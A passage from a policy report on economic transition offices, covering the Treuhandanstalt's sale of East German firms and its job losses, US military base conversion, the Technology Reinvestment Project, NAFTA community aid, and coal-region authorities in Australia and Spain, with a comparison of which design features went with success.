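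Parliament had much less influence. Its usual powers over spending did not apply to the agency, which was a legally separate body, and the subcommittee that monitored the agency relied on its goodwill for information. A committee of inquiry began work in 1993 and obtained more than 1,000 files, but the agency refused to show it the board's minutes or individual sale contracts.

The agency funded itself through sales and borrowing. In September 1990 German banks hesitated to lend it DM2.5 billion because the West German state had not yet accepted liability for its debts. After unification the state backed the agency, and a law of July 1992 gave its bonds the same status as the government's own. The agency received the top credit rating and sold about 40 percent of its bonds abroad. The unification treaty had allowed it to borrow DM25 billion a year, and by July 1993 the limit had risen to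 DM37 billion.

Several scholars have compared the agency to a lightning conductor because it drew anger that would otherwise have been directed at elected governments. An assassin shot and killed Rohwedder, a target of that anger, on April 1, 1991. The murder is usually attributed to the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group. Birgit Breuel succeeded Rohwedder as head of the agency.

### What happened to a firm

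Most East German industry belonged to conglomerates of up to twenty enterprises. The agency broke up many of them because it did not expect anyone to buy them whole. Their managers often resisted, arguing that the parts needed each other to supply the Soviet Union. The breakups increased the agency's number of firms from 8,000 to over 12,000.

Every firm with more than 500 employees received a supervisory board, which could dismiss the managers. Carlin and Mayer (1994), in *The Treuhandanstalt*, report that about 80 percent of the chairs came from other companies, mostly West German ones, and the rest from West German banks. Each firm then submitted an opening balance sheet in DM and a business plan. A committee of western managers, auditors and consultants graded each firm from 1 (profitable, with no need for restructuring) to 6 (impossible to save). The agency judged about 70 percent of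 firms potentially viable, while those graded 5 or 6 were due to close. Headquarters in Berlin generally handled firms with more than 1,500 employees, and fifteen branch offices handled the smaller ones, which did not receive standard grades.

If a firm had a chance of surviving, the agency wrote down its old debts to the East German state bank until its accounts resembled those of a similar West German company. Officials expected to cancel about three-quarters of the DM106 billion that firms owed.

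The agency sold most firms by negotiating with individual buyers. It learned early on that property developers wanted some firms only for their land, so it asked buyers what they would do with the business as well as what they would pay. Contracts came to include promises on jobs and investment, often with penalties for breaking them, and gave the agency a share of the gain if the buyer resold the firm within five years. Buyers who promised more paid less. The discount for each promised job was DM12,000 to DM15,000 at first and reached DM50,000 in some later deals. Some buyers paid one mark and also received investment grants. For large chemical firms, officials put the cost of permanent unemployment at DM300,000 a job, so selling at a heavy loss could still look cheaper than closure.

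The agency kept the firms it could not sell. From late 1992 it placed groups of ten to fifteen of them under management companies. It also agreed with the eastern states to restructure some large plants on which whole regions depended. When it closed a firm, it usually chose a form of liquidation that put saving the healthy parts ahead of paying creditors.

### The balance at the end of 1994

The agency stopped operating on December 31, 1994. Published totals of what it sold differ, mainly because they count different things. Kühl's *Privatization and its labour market effects in Eastern Germany*, a paper for the International Labour Office, shows that the agency's own running total included sales of parts of firms. The finance minister, Theo Waigel, announced the highest figure in December 1994, according to *Die Treuhandanstalt im Spiegel der wissenschaftlichen Forschung* (2019), a survey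 by the German parliament's research service.

| Source | Basis of the count | Sold | Closed or closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czada | 12,354 firms, end of 1994 | 6,546 wholly or mostly | 3,718 |
| Mergele and colleagues | 12,874 firms on the successor's register | Almost 60 percent | About 30 percent |
| Kühl | Whole firms, parts of firms and mining rights, to May 1993 | 12,360, of which 5,298 complete firms | 2,702 |
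| Waigel | "Privatisations" to December 1994 | Over 14,500 | Not given |

Most of the remaining firms went to local authorities or back to the owners from whom the East German state had taken them. Closing firms took much longer than selling them. Of the 3,718 closures that Czada lists, the agency had completed only 157.

Most jobs in the Treuhandanstalt's firms disappeared. Czada reports that firms the agency owned or had sold cut 2.95 million jobs between July 1990 and May 1994, 72 percent of the original number, which leaves about 1.15 million. The historian Marcus Böick puts the number that survived at just under 1.5 million, close to what buyers had promised. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since Kühl's surveys found 1.38 million jobs in April 1993 and firms expected to cut more.

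The agency lost DM256 billion in all. Estimates of what it earned from sales range from about DM30 billion to DM70 billion, partly because some buyers never paid in full.

Many of the buyers' job promises were weak. By the end of May 1993 buyers had promised 1.46 million jobs, but only 58 percent of these carried a penalty. Buyers had already broken 1,015 contracts covering 106,000 jobs. Kühl found that firms typically cut their workforce by 20 to 30 percent after leaving the agency, and that very few had to pay, since the fines might have bankrupted them. The fines were only DM5,000 to DM20,000 a job, so a buyer who had won a large discount could break the promise, pay the fine and still gain overall.

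### Where the dismissed workers went

Some people left these firms by choice, to work in western Germany or to retire early. As the economy worsened, the share of leavers who went straight into unemployment rose from 24 percent of those who had left by October 1991 to 43 percent of those in the April 1993 survey.

Employment companies took in a growing share of the other redundant workers. These companies, often founded jointly by the agency, unions and state governments, hired the workers and gave them training or subsidised work. The Federal Labour Office paid most of the cost. The old firms contributed rooms, equipment and staff, and the workers' severance pay, which averaged DM5,000 each, also helped fund the companies. The agency joined only after long arguments with the unions. It later came to depend on the employment companies because buyers wanted firms with fewer workers, and the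 rest needed somewhere to go.

In 1991 and 1992 there were 333 such companies with more than 130,000 workers. About 40 percent of the workers were in job creation schemes, such as work on public projects, and 17 percent were retraining. Another 35 percent were on short-time work, in which the Labour Office made up part of the pay for lost hours, and some of these workers had no hours. Of those who left the companies, about a third found a job outside, a tenth went to work in western Germany and a quarter became unemployed. Fewer than one in a hundred started a business. Nobody compared these workers with similar workers outside the companies, so the figures do not show whether the companies helped people find work.

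In 1992 the Labour Office spent DM46 billion in eastern Germany and the Treuhandanstalt spent DM42 billion, together equal to 38 percent of the region's output. Kühl thinks this spending may explain why almost three million people could leave their jobs without large-scale unrest.

### Whether it sold the right firms

The law required the agency to sell firms that could compete and close those that could not. The German government never commissioned an evaluation of whether the agency had done so. *The Big Sell* (Mergele, Lubczyk and Hennicke, 2025), in the *Journal of Public Economics*, was the first broad test, and their 2023 manuscript gives the details.

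They started with the successor body's register and kept the 10,877 firms that the agency had either sold or closed. For 6,190 of them, surveys that mostly covered 1991 gave revenue per worker, which the economists used as a measure of how competitive each firm was at the start. They added the marks that headquarters had given 588 firms, sale contracts from 17 manufacturing industries, and commercial records that followed 2,566 sold firms for twenty years. Then they estimated an equation of this form:

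outcome = constant + γ × log(revenue per worker) + industry + state + survey date + error

The outcomes included whether the agency sold the firm and whether the firm was still operating ten years later. The number γ measures how much an outcome changes with productivity among firms in the same industry and state, surveyed at the same time.

A firm with twice the revenue per worker of another was about 5 percentage points more likely to find a buyer, sold for roughly a third more, and was between 2 and 3 points more likely to be in business after ten years. These differences were consistent but not large. Across the whole range, the agency sold fewer than 40 percent of the least productive firms and about 70 percent of the most productive. The committee's marks also predicted sales. About 80 percent of firms with the best mark found buyers, but so did about half of those with the worst, which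 the agency had supposedly meant to close.

Half of the 2,566 sold firms were still operating after twenty years. Five years after the agency closed, the sold firms employed on average a third as many people as they had at the start, and after ten years a quarter as many.

The economists also asked whether selling a different set of firms would have worked better. They trained a computer model on the sold firms, using only facts available before the sale, and used it to predict how many of the closed firms would have survived under a private owner. They then considered hypothetical agencies that sold the same share of firms, about 66 percent, but chose them by other rules.

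| Firms chosen | Still operating after ten years |
|---|---|
| The agency's choice, actual result | 66.8% |
| The agency's choice, as the model predicts it | 71.3% |
| Those with the highest revenue per worker | 71.7% |
| Those with the best predicted chances | 96.7% |
| Those with the worst predicted chances | 55.5% |

So the agency did about as well as an official would have by ranking firms by revenue per worker, though the firms it chose had employed more people. On the 35th anniversary of unification, Lubczyk gave the agency a 3, or "satisfactory", on the German school scale of 1 to 6. In RFBerlin's *Treuhand deserves a grade of 3 for satisfactory for its privatisations* (2025), Lubczyk says a better selection could have saved almost 300,000 more jobs.

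That number is probably too high. The best case relies on knowledge of which firms survived, which nobody had in 1991. It also assumes that the closed firms could have found buyers and would have fared like sold firms with similar records, although buyers may have had good reasons to turn them down. And it counts everyone the surviving firms employed at the start, although most of those jobs later disappeared.

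Headquarters made better choices than the simple ranking by revenue per worker would have, while the branches did worse than the ranking. Headquarters had the rating committee, more money and better contacts with investors, and the branches could not find enough experienced staff. But headquarters also had the larger firms, which may have been easier to save, and the economists warn against reading too much into the difference.

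### Speed or restructuring first

The agency's motto was that privatisation is the best form of restructuring, but its critics wanted it to repair firms before selling them. In June 1991 members of the Bundestag who shared the critics' view proposed a replacement law to promote restructuring.

Kühl sets out much of the critics' case. Offering thousands of firms at once, during a recession, drove down prices. The agency looked at one firm at a time, and Czada points out that closing an unprofitable plant could ruin healthy suppliers nearby. Neither the agency nor the Labour Office was responsible for planning for an industry or a region, although together they spent the equivalent of more than a third of East Germany's output. *Privatization and Deindustrialization in East Germany*, a discussion paper, blames the government for giving the agency an inconsistent policy on jobs, which the agency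 had to put a value on when it negotiated a sale. Mining and manufacturing employment fell to a quarter of its earlier level.

Delay also cost money. In one survey, 84 percent of the agency's firms made losses in 1991, equal to a quarter of the value of their sales. Privatised firms planned to invest twice as much per worker in 1993 as firms the agency still owned, though buyers had presumably taken the better ones. Managers of unsold firms also knew far more about them than officials in Berlin did, which made it hard for the agency to direct restructuring. It still did a good deal of restructuring before sale, by splitting firms, cancelling debts and cutting staff, but it mainly lacked the money and time to modernise them, since its funding ended in 1994. In 1992, after the agency had sold most of what was easy to sell, the government shifted towards saving core plants, which suggests it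 had come to think the critics were partly right.

### The currency union

Another explanation is that most of the damage came before the agency sold its first firm. On July 1, 1990, East Germany adopted the Deutsche Mark, and wages were converted at one to one. The administrative scholar Wolfgang Seibel argues that this raised the value of the East German currency by about 400 percent, destroyed any medium-term chance of competing, and left the agency with hardly any choices. East Germans had demanded that rate, and politicians feared that workers would otherwise move west. Wages in the agency's firms then rose by 86 percent between spring 1991 and spring 1993, while the firms lost their Soviet customers.

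The economist George Akerlof and colleagues estimated in 1991 that fewer than 10 percent of jobs in the conglomerates were in businesses that could cover even their running costs. The estimate used prices and costs at the time of the union, so the agency's later mistakes cannot explain it. Seibel gives a strong explanation of why most of the jobs were in danger, but he explains less about which firms survived, what buyers paid or whether they kept their promises, and the agency did have choices about those. Böick also disputes that the path was inevitable, since the decisive choices came one after another in the spring of 1990.

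### Western buyers, fraud and anger

Böick estimates that about 85 percent of medium and large sales went to West German investors. Mergele and colleagues, who included small firms, found that West Germans were the majority owners of 45 percent of sold firms in 1995, or 60 percent when weighted by revenue. A press release on an earlier version of the study, ZEW's *Treuhand Sold Productive Firms Mainly to West German Buyers*, gave higher shares of 51 and 64 percent. By all these figures, West Germans tended to buy the larger and more productive firms. They had savings, bank credit and experience of running companies in a market. The negotiated sales at least did not create oligarchs. The twenty largest owners controlled about 8 percent of the sold firms' original jobs, while a comparable study of Russia found that the 22 largest owners controlled 42 percent of employment.

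After five years, western-owned firms had survived about as often as eastern-owned firms of similar productivity, and after twenty years they were about 9 percentage points more likely to be open. Many East Germans believe that western companies bought competitors to shut them, but these survival rates suggest that this was not common. However, the ownership records date from 1995, so a firm bought in 1991 and closed in 1992 would probably be missing.

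The agency suspected fraud or other irregularities in about 1,000 of its 70,000 contracts. The true number may be higher, since the consultants who valued firms had reasons to side with buyers, and new owners could strip machines and cash even from honestly priced firms. The best known case concerned sales to insiders at the Halle branch. The agency kept contracts confidential to protect business plans and negotiations, but this increased suspicion because outsiders could not tell legitimate deals from corrupt ones.

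Three decades later, only 10 percent of East Germans judged the Treuhandanstalt's work a success. Allen (2023) declines to pass a verdict on the agency in *Investing Foreigners in Eastern Germany*, a history based on its files. In the foreword, the series editors call it one-sided to treat the agency as a bureaucratic failure, because politicians kept adding to its original task, including dealing with old debts, pollution and labour policy.

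### What the successor inherited

On January 1, 1995 the Treuhandanstalt became the Federal Agency for Unification-Related Special Tasks (BvS, from its German name). The BvS had to check that buyers kept their promises and wind up some 3,500 firms, and the federal budget paid for the remaining work. Other new bodies took over the unsold companies, the property and the claims of former owners. The Treuhandanstalt had sold only 187 square kilometres of land and was leasing out more than 12,000.

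Its debts went into a fund for East Germany's financial legacy, which held DM420 billion in debt that the government expected to pay off in about thirty years. The BvS ran the remaining operations until 2003. It still existed in 2019, formally in liquidation, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

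## Converting military bases, arms plants and mining regions

The Treuhandanstalt had no duty to plan for a town whose main employers all closed. In the United States, a small office in the Defense Department has had roughly that job since 1961, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set up the Office of Economic Adjustment to help communities around the military bases he was closing. Congress renamed it the Office of Local Defense Community Cooperation in 2021. The office pays for planning and puts communities in touch with other agencies. It owns none of the land, and most of the federal money for these communities comes from elsewhere.

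### From the closure list to a new owner

For years members of Congress protected the bases in their own districts. In 1988 Congress gave the choice of which bases to close to an independent commission, and it did the same with new commissions in 1991, 1993 and 1995. Congress could reject a commission's list only as a whole, so no member could save one base without saving all of them. GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2005) counts 97 major closures in the four rounds, along with hundreds of smaller changes. The armed services had about six years to carry out each list, which gave towns far more notice than most factory closures do.

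Local governments first had to agree on who would represent them, since a base often lay in both a city and a county, which wanted different things. The Office of Economic Adjustment recognised one local redevelopment authority for each base and gave it a grant to hire planners and draw up a reuse plan. Meanwhile, the military offered the land to other federal agencies. Land that no agency wanted became surplus, and under a 1994 law the authority had to consider requests from groups that house homeless people. The military service that owned the base then decided how to dispose of each parcel, usually following the local plan.

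By September 2004 the services had transferred 72 percent of the 504,000 acres they no longer needed. About a fifth of the total went to other federal agencies. The rest of the transferred land went to new owners in these ways, according to GAO (the shares are rounded):

| Method | Terms | Share of acres |
|---|---|---|
| Economic development | To the redevelopment authority, to create jobs; usually free from 2000 | 32% |
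| Conservation | To non-profit groups and their partners, to protect natural resources | 22% |
| Special act of Congress | Set case by case | 19% |
| Public benefit | To state or local bodies for airports, schools or parks, at little or no cost | 18% |
| Sale | Negotiated or public sale | 4% |
| Other | Return to an earlier owner, or the end of a lease | 7% |

The Defense Department had expected to raise about $4.7 billion from land sales but raised about $595 million. In the 1940s Congress had told the surplus property agencies to seek a good price while also pursuing many social aims. In these closures it mostly gave up on getting a good price. Officials and communities told GAO that free transfers also ended long arguments over what the land was worth. Congress partly reversed itself before the next round of closures, in 2005, when it told the department to seek fair market value.

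Pollution caused most of the delay. Fuel, chemicals and unexploded shells had contaminated many bases, and the government normally had to clean the land before giving it away. The department had spent $8.3 billion on this by the end of fiscal year 2003 and expected to spend another $3.6 billion. Leasing buildings to communities during the cleanup helped somewhat, as did a change in 1996 that let the government hand over some land early while remaining responsible for the pollution.

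Progress in transferring acreage was smaller than it looks. Most of the increase from 42 percent in 2002 came from two remote sites, a naval air station at Adak in Alaska and an army depot in California whose land went to conservation. Without them, the share transferred by 2004 would have been about 47 percent.

### How many jobs came back

The four rounds eliminated 129,649 civilian Defense Department jobs on the bases. By October 2003 the new users of those bases had created 92,921 jobs, or 72 percent as many, up from 62 percent in GAO's previous count. In the first seven months of 2004, 43 of the 62 affected communities had unemployment at or below the national average of 5.8 percent. Between 1999 and 2001, incomes grew faster in 30 of the communities than in the country as a whole.

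These figures are weak evidence of how much the planning helped. The job count leaves out uniformed personnel, losses at shops and contractors off the base, and new jobs elsewhere in the area. It does not compare wages, and it counts a company that moved onto the base from across town as a gain. Comparisons with the national average also reflect everything else happening in a local economy. Austin, Texas, was one of three communities where real income per person fell between 1999 and 2001, and the collapse of the technology boom is a more likely cause than the loss of Bergstrom Air Force Base several years earlier.

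The economists Mark Hooker and Michael Knetter studied county employment and income around 57 bases that closed between 1971 and 1994. On average the counties lost the jobs on the base but few others, and income per person hardly changed. One reason is that soldiers and their families usually move to another posting. They stop spending money in the town, but they also do not look for work there, whereas most dismissed miners or factory workers stay. Base closures are therefore easier to handle than most of the cases transition offices face.

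The Congressional Research Service (2012) reviewed existing studies and reached a similar conclusion. Closures often caused distress at first but generally did less damage than communities had feared, though rural areas suffered more and recovered more slowly. In 2004 unemployment was 15.8 percent in Merced County, California, near the former Castle Air Force Base, and 10.2 percent in Iosco County, Michigan, near Wurtsmith. Merced's farm economy has had high unemployment for other reasons too, so its rate is a poor measure of the closure's effect.

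The recovery of individual bases depended heavily on local conditions. Government Executive's *Most local communities recovering from base closures, GAO finds* (2002) reports that about 80 tenants with more than 4,200 jobs had moved into the naval shipyard at Charleston, South Carolina, which closed in 1996. The state had put its own money into redevelopment. Communities around Fort Ord in California faced a $500 million bill to make the base's roads and pipes fit for new businesses. A weak economy in northern Maine held back the reuse of Loring Air Force Base.

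Federal agencies had spent about $1.9 billion on these communities by 2004, or nearly $15,000 for each civilian job lost. The Federal Aviation Administration paid $760 million, mostly to turn military airfields into civilian ones, and the Commerce Department paid $611 million for roads, demolition and local loan funds. The Office of Economic Adjustment paid only $280 million. This division of work was probably sensible, because the office could direct communities to the right agency without needing its own airport or training programmes.

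In the 2005 round, local representatives told GAO that the office supported them well, but some of those near closed Army bases complained that the Army had let buildings deteriorate too far for reuse. The office could not make the Army spend more on them. The Congressional Research Service (2008) pointed out that the 2005 round also relocated more forces than it cut. About 20 communities expected a combined 170,000 extra workers, so the office, which was set up to deal with closures, also had to help towns find enough housing and school places.

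### Paying arms firms to enter civilian markets

In 1945 many manufacturers could go back to the cars and appliances they had made before the war, but the arms firms that faced cuts after the Cold War had often never sold anything to the public. *The Technology Reinvestment Project* (Schmidt 1993), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, put the expected loss at 1.4 million defence-related jobs between 1992 and 1998.

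Congress created eight programmes in 1992 to help firms develop and use technology with both military and civilian markets. The Clinton administration launched them together in March 1993 as the Technology Reinvestment Project. They had about $480 million in the first year, as part of a five-year defence conversion plan worth more than $19 billion. Roughly $262 million of the first-year money was for developing new technology, $190 million for helping mostly small firms adopt existing methods, and $29 million for teaching manufacturing.

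The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, managed the project with five civilian agencies. To get funding, arms firms had to apply in teams with commercial companies, universities or laboratories, pay at least half the cost, and show that the product could be commercially viable within five years without more federal money. Government experts and outside reviewers scored the proposals. The first competition drew 2,850 proposals asking for $8.5 billion, and ARPA and its partners funded 212 of them. Congress had tried to reserve nearly a quarter of the first year's money for particular projects and technologies, but the administration insisted on open competition.

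One grant went to Hi-Shear Technology, a company that made explosive devices for the space and defence industries. It worked with a Californian fire department on tools for freeing people from crashed cars, and was soon making and selling two metal cutters. A conversion programme would count that as a success, but when the firm dropped the explosive technology from one piece of equipment, ARPA reduced the grant because the project no longer did as much to preserve military skills.

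Clinton promoted the project as "Operation Restore Jobs", and unions and peace groups supported it in the hope of replacing lost defence work. Schmidt had already warned that it was unlikely to reduce layoffs much in the next few years. According to *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), the officials who ran it never regarded it as a jobs programme. They aimed to give the military cheaper access to the best commercial technology.

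The Technology Reinvestment Project's careful design also lost it allies. Grants averaged only about $5.8 million, some arms firms did not welcome working with new competitors, and open competition left members of Congress with no local projects to defend. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a Commerce Department programme with more than 40 advice centres in over 30 states, grew under the same Republican Congress that turned against the Technology Reinvestment Project.

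Congress wanted proof that the projects funded by the Technology Reinvestment Project helped the armed forces. Cooper (1995), in *Technology Reinvestment Project*, told senators that GAO had examined 11 of them, picked at random, and found that six clearly aimed at military needs and five helped indirectly. In April 1995 Congress required military representatives to form a majority on the selection panels. It also cut the programme's funding by $300 million, or 68 percent (AIP, *Commerce Dept. Funding Cut; Additional Cuts Loom in the Future*, 1995). The programme ended after fiscal year 1996 and was replaced by one with a more military purpose.

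SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits* summarises a later review of 112 of the 133 technology development projects. A third had produced something the armed forces used, compared with an estimated 18 percent for ordinary military research. A third had reached the commercial market, and the reviewers expected another 61 percent to follow soon. That forecast would have meant almost no commercial failures, which is very unusual for new technology. The agency that had run the Technology Reinvestment Project also paid for the review. Many firms said the grant had sped up work they already planned to do. The review did not examine jobs, so it cannot show whether the programme helped the workers or towns that had depended on arms orders.

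### Community aid attached to trade deals

Congress created the Community Adjustment and Investment Program in December 1993, in the law that approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The program was for places that lost jobs to trade with Mexico or Canada, and it supplemented the aid to individual workers. It received $22.5 million at first and another $20 million later.

The Treasury chaired a committee of six agencies that ran the programme from Washington. The committee took until June 1997 to issue guidelines and began reviewing applications that September, nearly four years after the law passed. To save on staff, it worked mainly through loan guarantees from the Agriculture Department and the Small Business Administration, which agreed to repay a bank part of a loan if the borrower defaulted.

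A county generally qualified if more than 500 workers in an urban area, or 300 in a rural one, were certified as having lost their jobs, or being at risk of losing them, because of NAFTA trade. Its unemployment rate also had to be at least one percentage point above the national rate. GAO's 2000 audit, *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, found that 228 counties qualified but only 83 had used the programme. The Treasury did not notify eligible counties directly.

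By June 2000 the programme had supported $257 million of finance, almost all through guarantees. Businesses had forecast 9,208 new or saved jobs when they applied, but nobody had checked these forecasts. Most of the bankers and business owners GAO interviewed said the Small Business Administration loans would have gone ahead without the programme. The committee endorsed a pilot grant for job training in New Mexico in July 1999 and announced its first grant competition that October. Applications were due in January 2000, but the committee did not approve the winners until August.

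The programme's closing report, USCAIP's *U.S. Community Adjustment and Investment Program Impact Report*, lists about 20,000 jobs created and 13,000 preserved. The programme spent about $47 million, including money that borrowers had repaid, or roughly $1,400 a job. That is too low to be a believable cost for jobs that would not otherwise have existed. The last grant helped San Juan, a small Texas town, attract a car dealership with 50 jobs, but the dealership probably took some of its sales from dealers in neighbouring towns.

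A community branch of trade adjustment assistance did even less. Congress created it in the 2009 stimulus law, and in 2010 the Commerce Department gave $36.8 million to 36 communities. GAO's 2012 report, also called *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, shows that 21 of the grants paid for construction, such as a $3 million road and rail overpass for an industrial area in Danville, Illinois. The administration argued that an existing Commerce Department programme could do the same work more cheaply, and Congress repealed the branch in 2012. Recipients of the construction grants were not due to report their first job figures until 2013, or their final ones until 2019, so those figures could not have influenced the repeal. Equitable Growth judges that the place-based part of trade aid was too small to evaluate properly.

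### A coal valley in Australia

In November 2016 the French energy company ENGIE announced that it would close the Hazelwood power station and its coal mine, in the Latrobe Valley in Victoria, Australia, in March 2017. About 750 people worked there, including contractors. The state government quickly set up the Latrobe Valley Authority, with staff based in the valley, as part of a package worth A$266 million. The authority helped workers find training and jobs, gave businesses incentives to hire them, and paid for local projects.

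The authority's most original scheme let older workers at the valley's other power stations retire early with public support, and people from Hazelwood took their places. The authority could not make the other companies join, so it needed employers and unions to agree. It hoped to move 150 workers, but fewer than 100 transferred. Those who did kept similar work at similar pay without leaving the valley, which retraining seldom achieves.

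Attracting a new industry was harder. In 2018 the state announced an electric vehicle factory with 500 jobs in the town of Morwell, but the project had collapsed by 2021. Unemployment in the area was well above the state average before Hazelwood closed and remained above it. The Latrobe Valley has also lost timber and paper jobs since the closure, so its unemployment rate is a poor measure of the authority's performance.

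Australian governments responded to the short notice at Hazelwood by requiring more of employers. Owners of large power stations must now announce a closure at least three years ahead, and the owner of Yallourn, another station in the valley, gave seven years' notice that it would close in 2028. In December 2024 a national Net Zero Economy Authority began work, with about A$400 million over five years. It can ask the Fair Work Commission, the country's workplace tribunal, to order the owner of a closing coal or gas power station, and firms that depend on the station, to give workers time for training and job advice. The authority cannot stop a closure or make another company hire anyone, and the largest closures it was designed for have yet to happen.

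### What land and a local office added

A base redevelopment authority with title to a shipyard or runway could do things that the NAFTA committee could not. It could rent out a warehouse within months and put the rent into repairs. Under the free transfers of 2000, it had to spend early income from the property on redevelopment, which gave it a budget that did not depend on Washington. It could turn down a tenant to keep a pier for a better one, and wait out a recession without reapplying for a grant. Its staff did not have to prove that trade, or anything else, had caused each local job loss.

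The NAFTA programme had to wait for a bank or a local group to propose something. Its budget was small, and a larger one would still have passed through a committee that took months to approve a loan. The Latrobe Valley Authority was closer to the people it served, but what it could offer companies was much less attractive than a deep-water shipyard. The power station and the mine stayed in private hands, and the owner had to spend years making the pit safe.

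A public body can also use assets other than land this way. When a coal power station closed in 2020 at Andorra, in the Spanish province of Teruel, the government kept control of its connection to the electricity grid, which wind and solar developers badly wanted. In 2022 it awarded most of that capacity to the energy company Endesa, after a contest that scored bidders on local jobs, training and technology. Spain's Just Transition Institute, which negotiates plans with former coal areas, could therefore offer those areas more than a grant. The method works only if the closed plant leaves behind something investors want, which northern Maine lacked even with a free airfield.

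Owning the site does not ensure that the people who lost their jobs get the new ones. None of GAO's counts show how many of the new jobs went to former base employees. Cleanup and rebuilding often took ten years or more, and by then many of those workers would have moved away or retired. A redevelopment authority could restore a town's tax revenue and total employment but do little for the workers dismissed in the first year.

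## Which features went with success

No single number can rank redevelopment authorities, release schemes and surplus property boards, because their work was so different. The table lists the features that people usually credit or blame, beside each office's results for reach, help and timing. Deciding what counts as a clear goal or a strong sponsor takes some judgement.

| Office | Goal | Power over others | Money | Own delivery staff | Deadline | Sponsor | Result |
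|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War mobilization and reconversion office | Broad | Orders to agencies | No programme budget | Very few | Act due to expire in 1947 | Roosevelt, then Truman | Ended disputes; weaker after 1945 |
| Contract settlement | One: quick payment | Common rules for buying agencies | Advances and loans | None; agencies' own teams | 60 days to clear a plant | Congress, agencies and firms | 83% of cancelled contracts settled by end of 1945 |
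| Surplus property bodies | Twenty aims | Rules for selling agencies | Goods to sell | None until 1946 | No firm date | Divided Congress | Under a quarter sold by end of 1945 |
| British army release, January 1919 | Industry's needs | Full, over releases | Army's own | Army | None | Army Council | Fast, but strikes ended the rule |
| British release scheme, 1945 | Fair order of release | Full, over releases | Paid leave | Forces and job offices | None | Ernest Bevin | Over 4 million released; rule held |
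| Ministry of Reconstruction | Broad | Advice only | Little | None | None | Lloyd George, loosely | Few plans carried out |
| Year 2000 council | One: working computers | Persuasion | Emergency funds went to agencies | None | Fixed by the calendar | Clinton | Few failures; own effect unclear |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Inform committees | None | Yearly vote | Up to 143 | None | Its own board | Useful to few members; closed |
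| Trade aid, 1962–1974 | Help import victims | None | Generous benefits | Tariff Commission, states | None | Kennedy and unions | Reached very few |
| Trade aid, 1975–1981 | The same | None | $3.9 billion | Labor Department, states | Expiry dates | Unions, before trade votes | Wider reach; help came late |
| Treuhandanstalt | Sell fast, but also save jobs | Ownership | Sales and borrowing | About 4,000 | End of 1994 | Federal government | Most firms sold; most jobs lost |
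| Base conversion | New use for the site | Often title to the land | Land, rent and grants | Local | About six years' notice | Congress and local governments | 72% as many civilian jobs by 2003 |
| NAFTA community programme | Jobs in places hit by trade | None | $42.5 million | None | None | Weak after the 1993 vote | Used by 83 of 228 eligible counties |

No single feature in the table separates the offices that did well from those that did badly. The Year 2000 council met its deadline without the power to give anyone orders, while the Treuhandanstalt owned its firms and most of their jobs still disappeared. Four comparisons are more useful because each holds the country, the period or the task nearly constant: contract settlement with surplus property, Britain's release of soldiers in 1919 with its release in 1945, trade aid before and after the 1974 Act, and the Treuhandanstalt's headquarters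 with its branches.

### One measurable goal

Congress set up the contract settlement and surplus sales programmes in the same year, under the same parent office. Settlement officials had one aim and could measure their progress in contracts and dollars. Sales officials had twenty aims, several in conflict, and did far worse. The economy, the president and the parent office's power to give orders were the same for both programmes, so they cannot explain the gap. But the programmes differed in more than their aims, since selling was also the harder job and the work was divided differently.

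Research on regulators also favours fewer goals. *Structured to Fail*, a Cato Institute review of a book by Carrigan, reports that agencies with several purposes generally perform worse than others, but that breaking up a poor agency does not guarantee a better one. The review also shows how an easily counted goal can mislead. The Minerals Management Service both oversaw offshore oil drilling and raised revenue from leases. Congress and the industry were satisfied while the revenue grew, until the 2010 oil spill.

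A clear goal can also be the wrong one. Britain's first plan for releasing soldiers put industry's needs ahead of everything else, and the soldiers refused to accept it. The Treuhandanstalt could easily count sales and sold quickly, but many of the job promises it got from buyers carried no penalty if broken.

### Power to give orders

The American reconversion office became legally stronger in October 1944, when Congress wrote its power to give orders into law. Within a year it had less influence, because Truman did not treat its director as his deputy and the war was over. The Surplus Property Board worked under the same director and, despite his authority, did not write its regulations on time.

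Giving orders mattered most when agencies disagreed over the same resources. The Year 2000 council could manage without giving orders because companies already wanted working computers.

The table probably makes strong powers look less useful than they are. Governments tend to grant them for the hardest jobs, such as running a war economy or selling an entire country's industry, and those jobs often go badly whatever the office does.

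### One head or a board

Surplus sales were slow under single administrators as well as under the three-member board, so that programme cannot show which arrangement works better.

For a larger sample, Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated how long 416 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 would last, with an equation of this form:

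ln(years until closure) = constant + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error

Each feature multiplies an agency's expected life by e^β. For a board or commission, β was −0.69, so its expected life was about half that of a similar agency with a single head. Fixed terms for leaders had a β of 0.43, and a limit on how many leaders could come from one party had a β of 1.16. For a board with both protections, the three values sum to 0.90, giving it about two and a half times the expected life of a similar single-headed agency without them. The estimate for fixed terms is less certain than the others.

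These figures measure whether agencies survived, not the quality of their work. Lewis also counted an agency as closed when something stronger replaced it, as when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four narcotics agencies. Still, the result fits the cases fairly well. An office that has to act quickly is better off with one head. The Office of Technology Assessment needed both parties to believe its reports, and its evenly split board helped once board members stopped choosing the staff.

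### Existing services and skilled staff

Contract settlement and surplus sales both relied on existing agencies, so that alone cannot explain why settlement was much faster. The agencies that settled contracts were finishing their own business, while the sellers depended on other bodies for both the goods they sold and the rules they followed. The NAFTA programme also used existing services, but most of the small-business loans it supported would apparently have been made without it.

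The Treuhandanstalt's headquarters and branches worked under the same law in the same few years, but headquarters made better choices about which firms to sell. This was probably in part because the branches were short of experienced staff, though headquarters also handled the larger firms. Because both followed the same policy, comparing them cannot show whether the agency should have sold firms so fast.

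### Simple rules for eligibility

The best test of a simple rule comes from a few weeks in early 1919, when the British army stopped releasing soldiers according to their occupations and job offers and began releasing them mainly by age, length of service and wounds. It had the same ships as before, and no later strike matched the one at Calais. The government also raised pay and extended leave in those weeks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new rule alone.

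The 1945 scheme also shows that such a rule can last through the release of more than four million people. Airmen still went on strike over the pace, and the scheme does not show that a fair order of release helps people find jobs.

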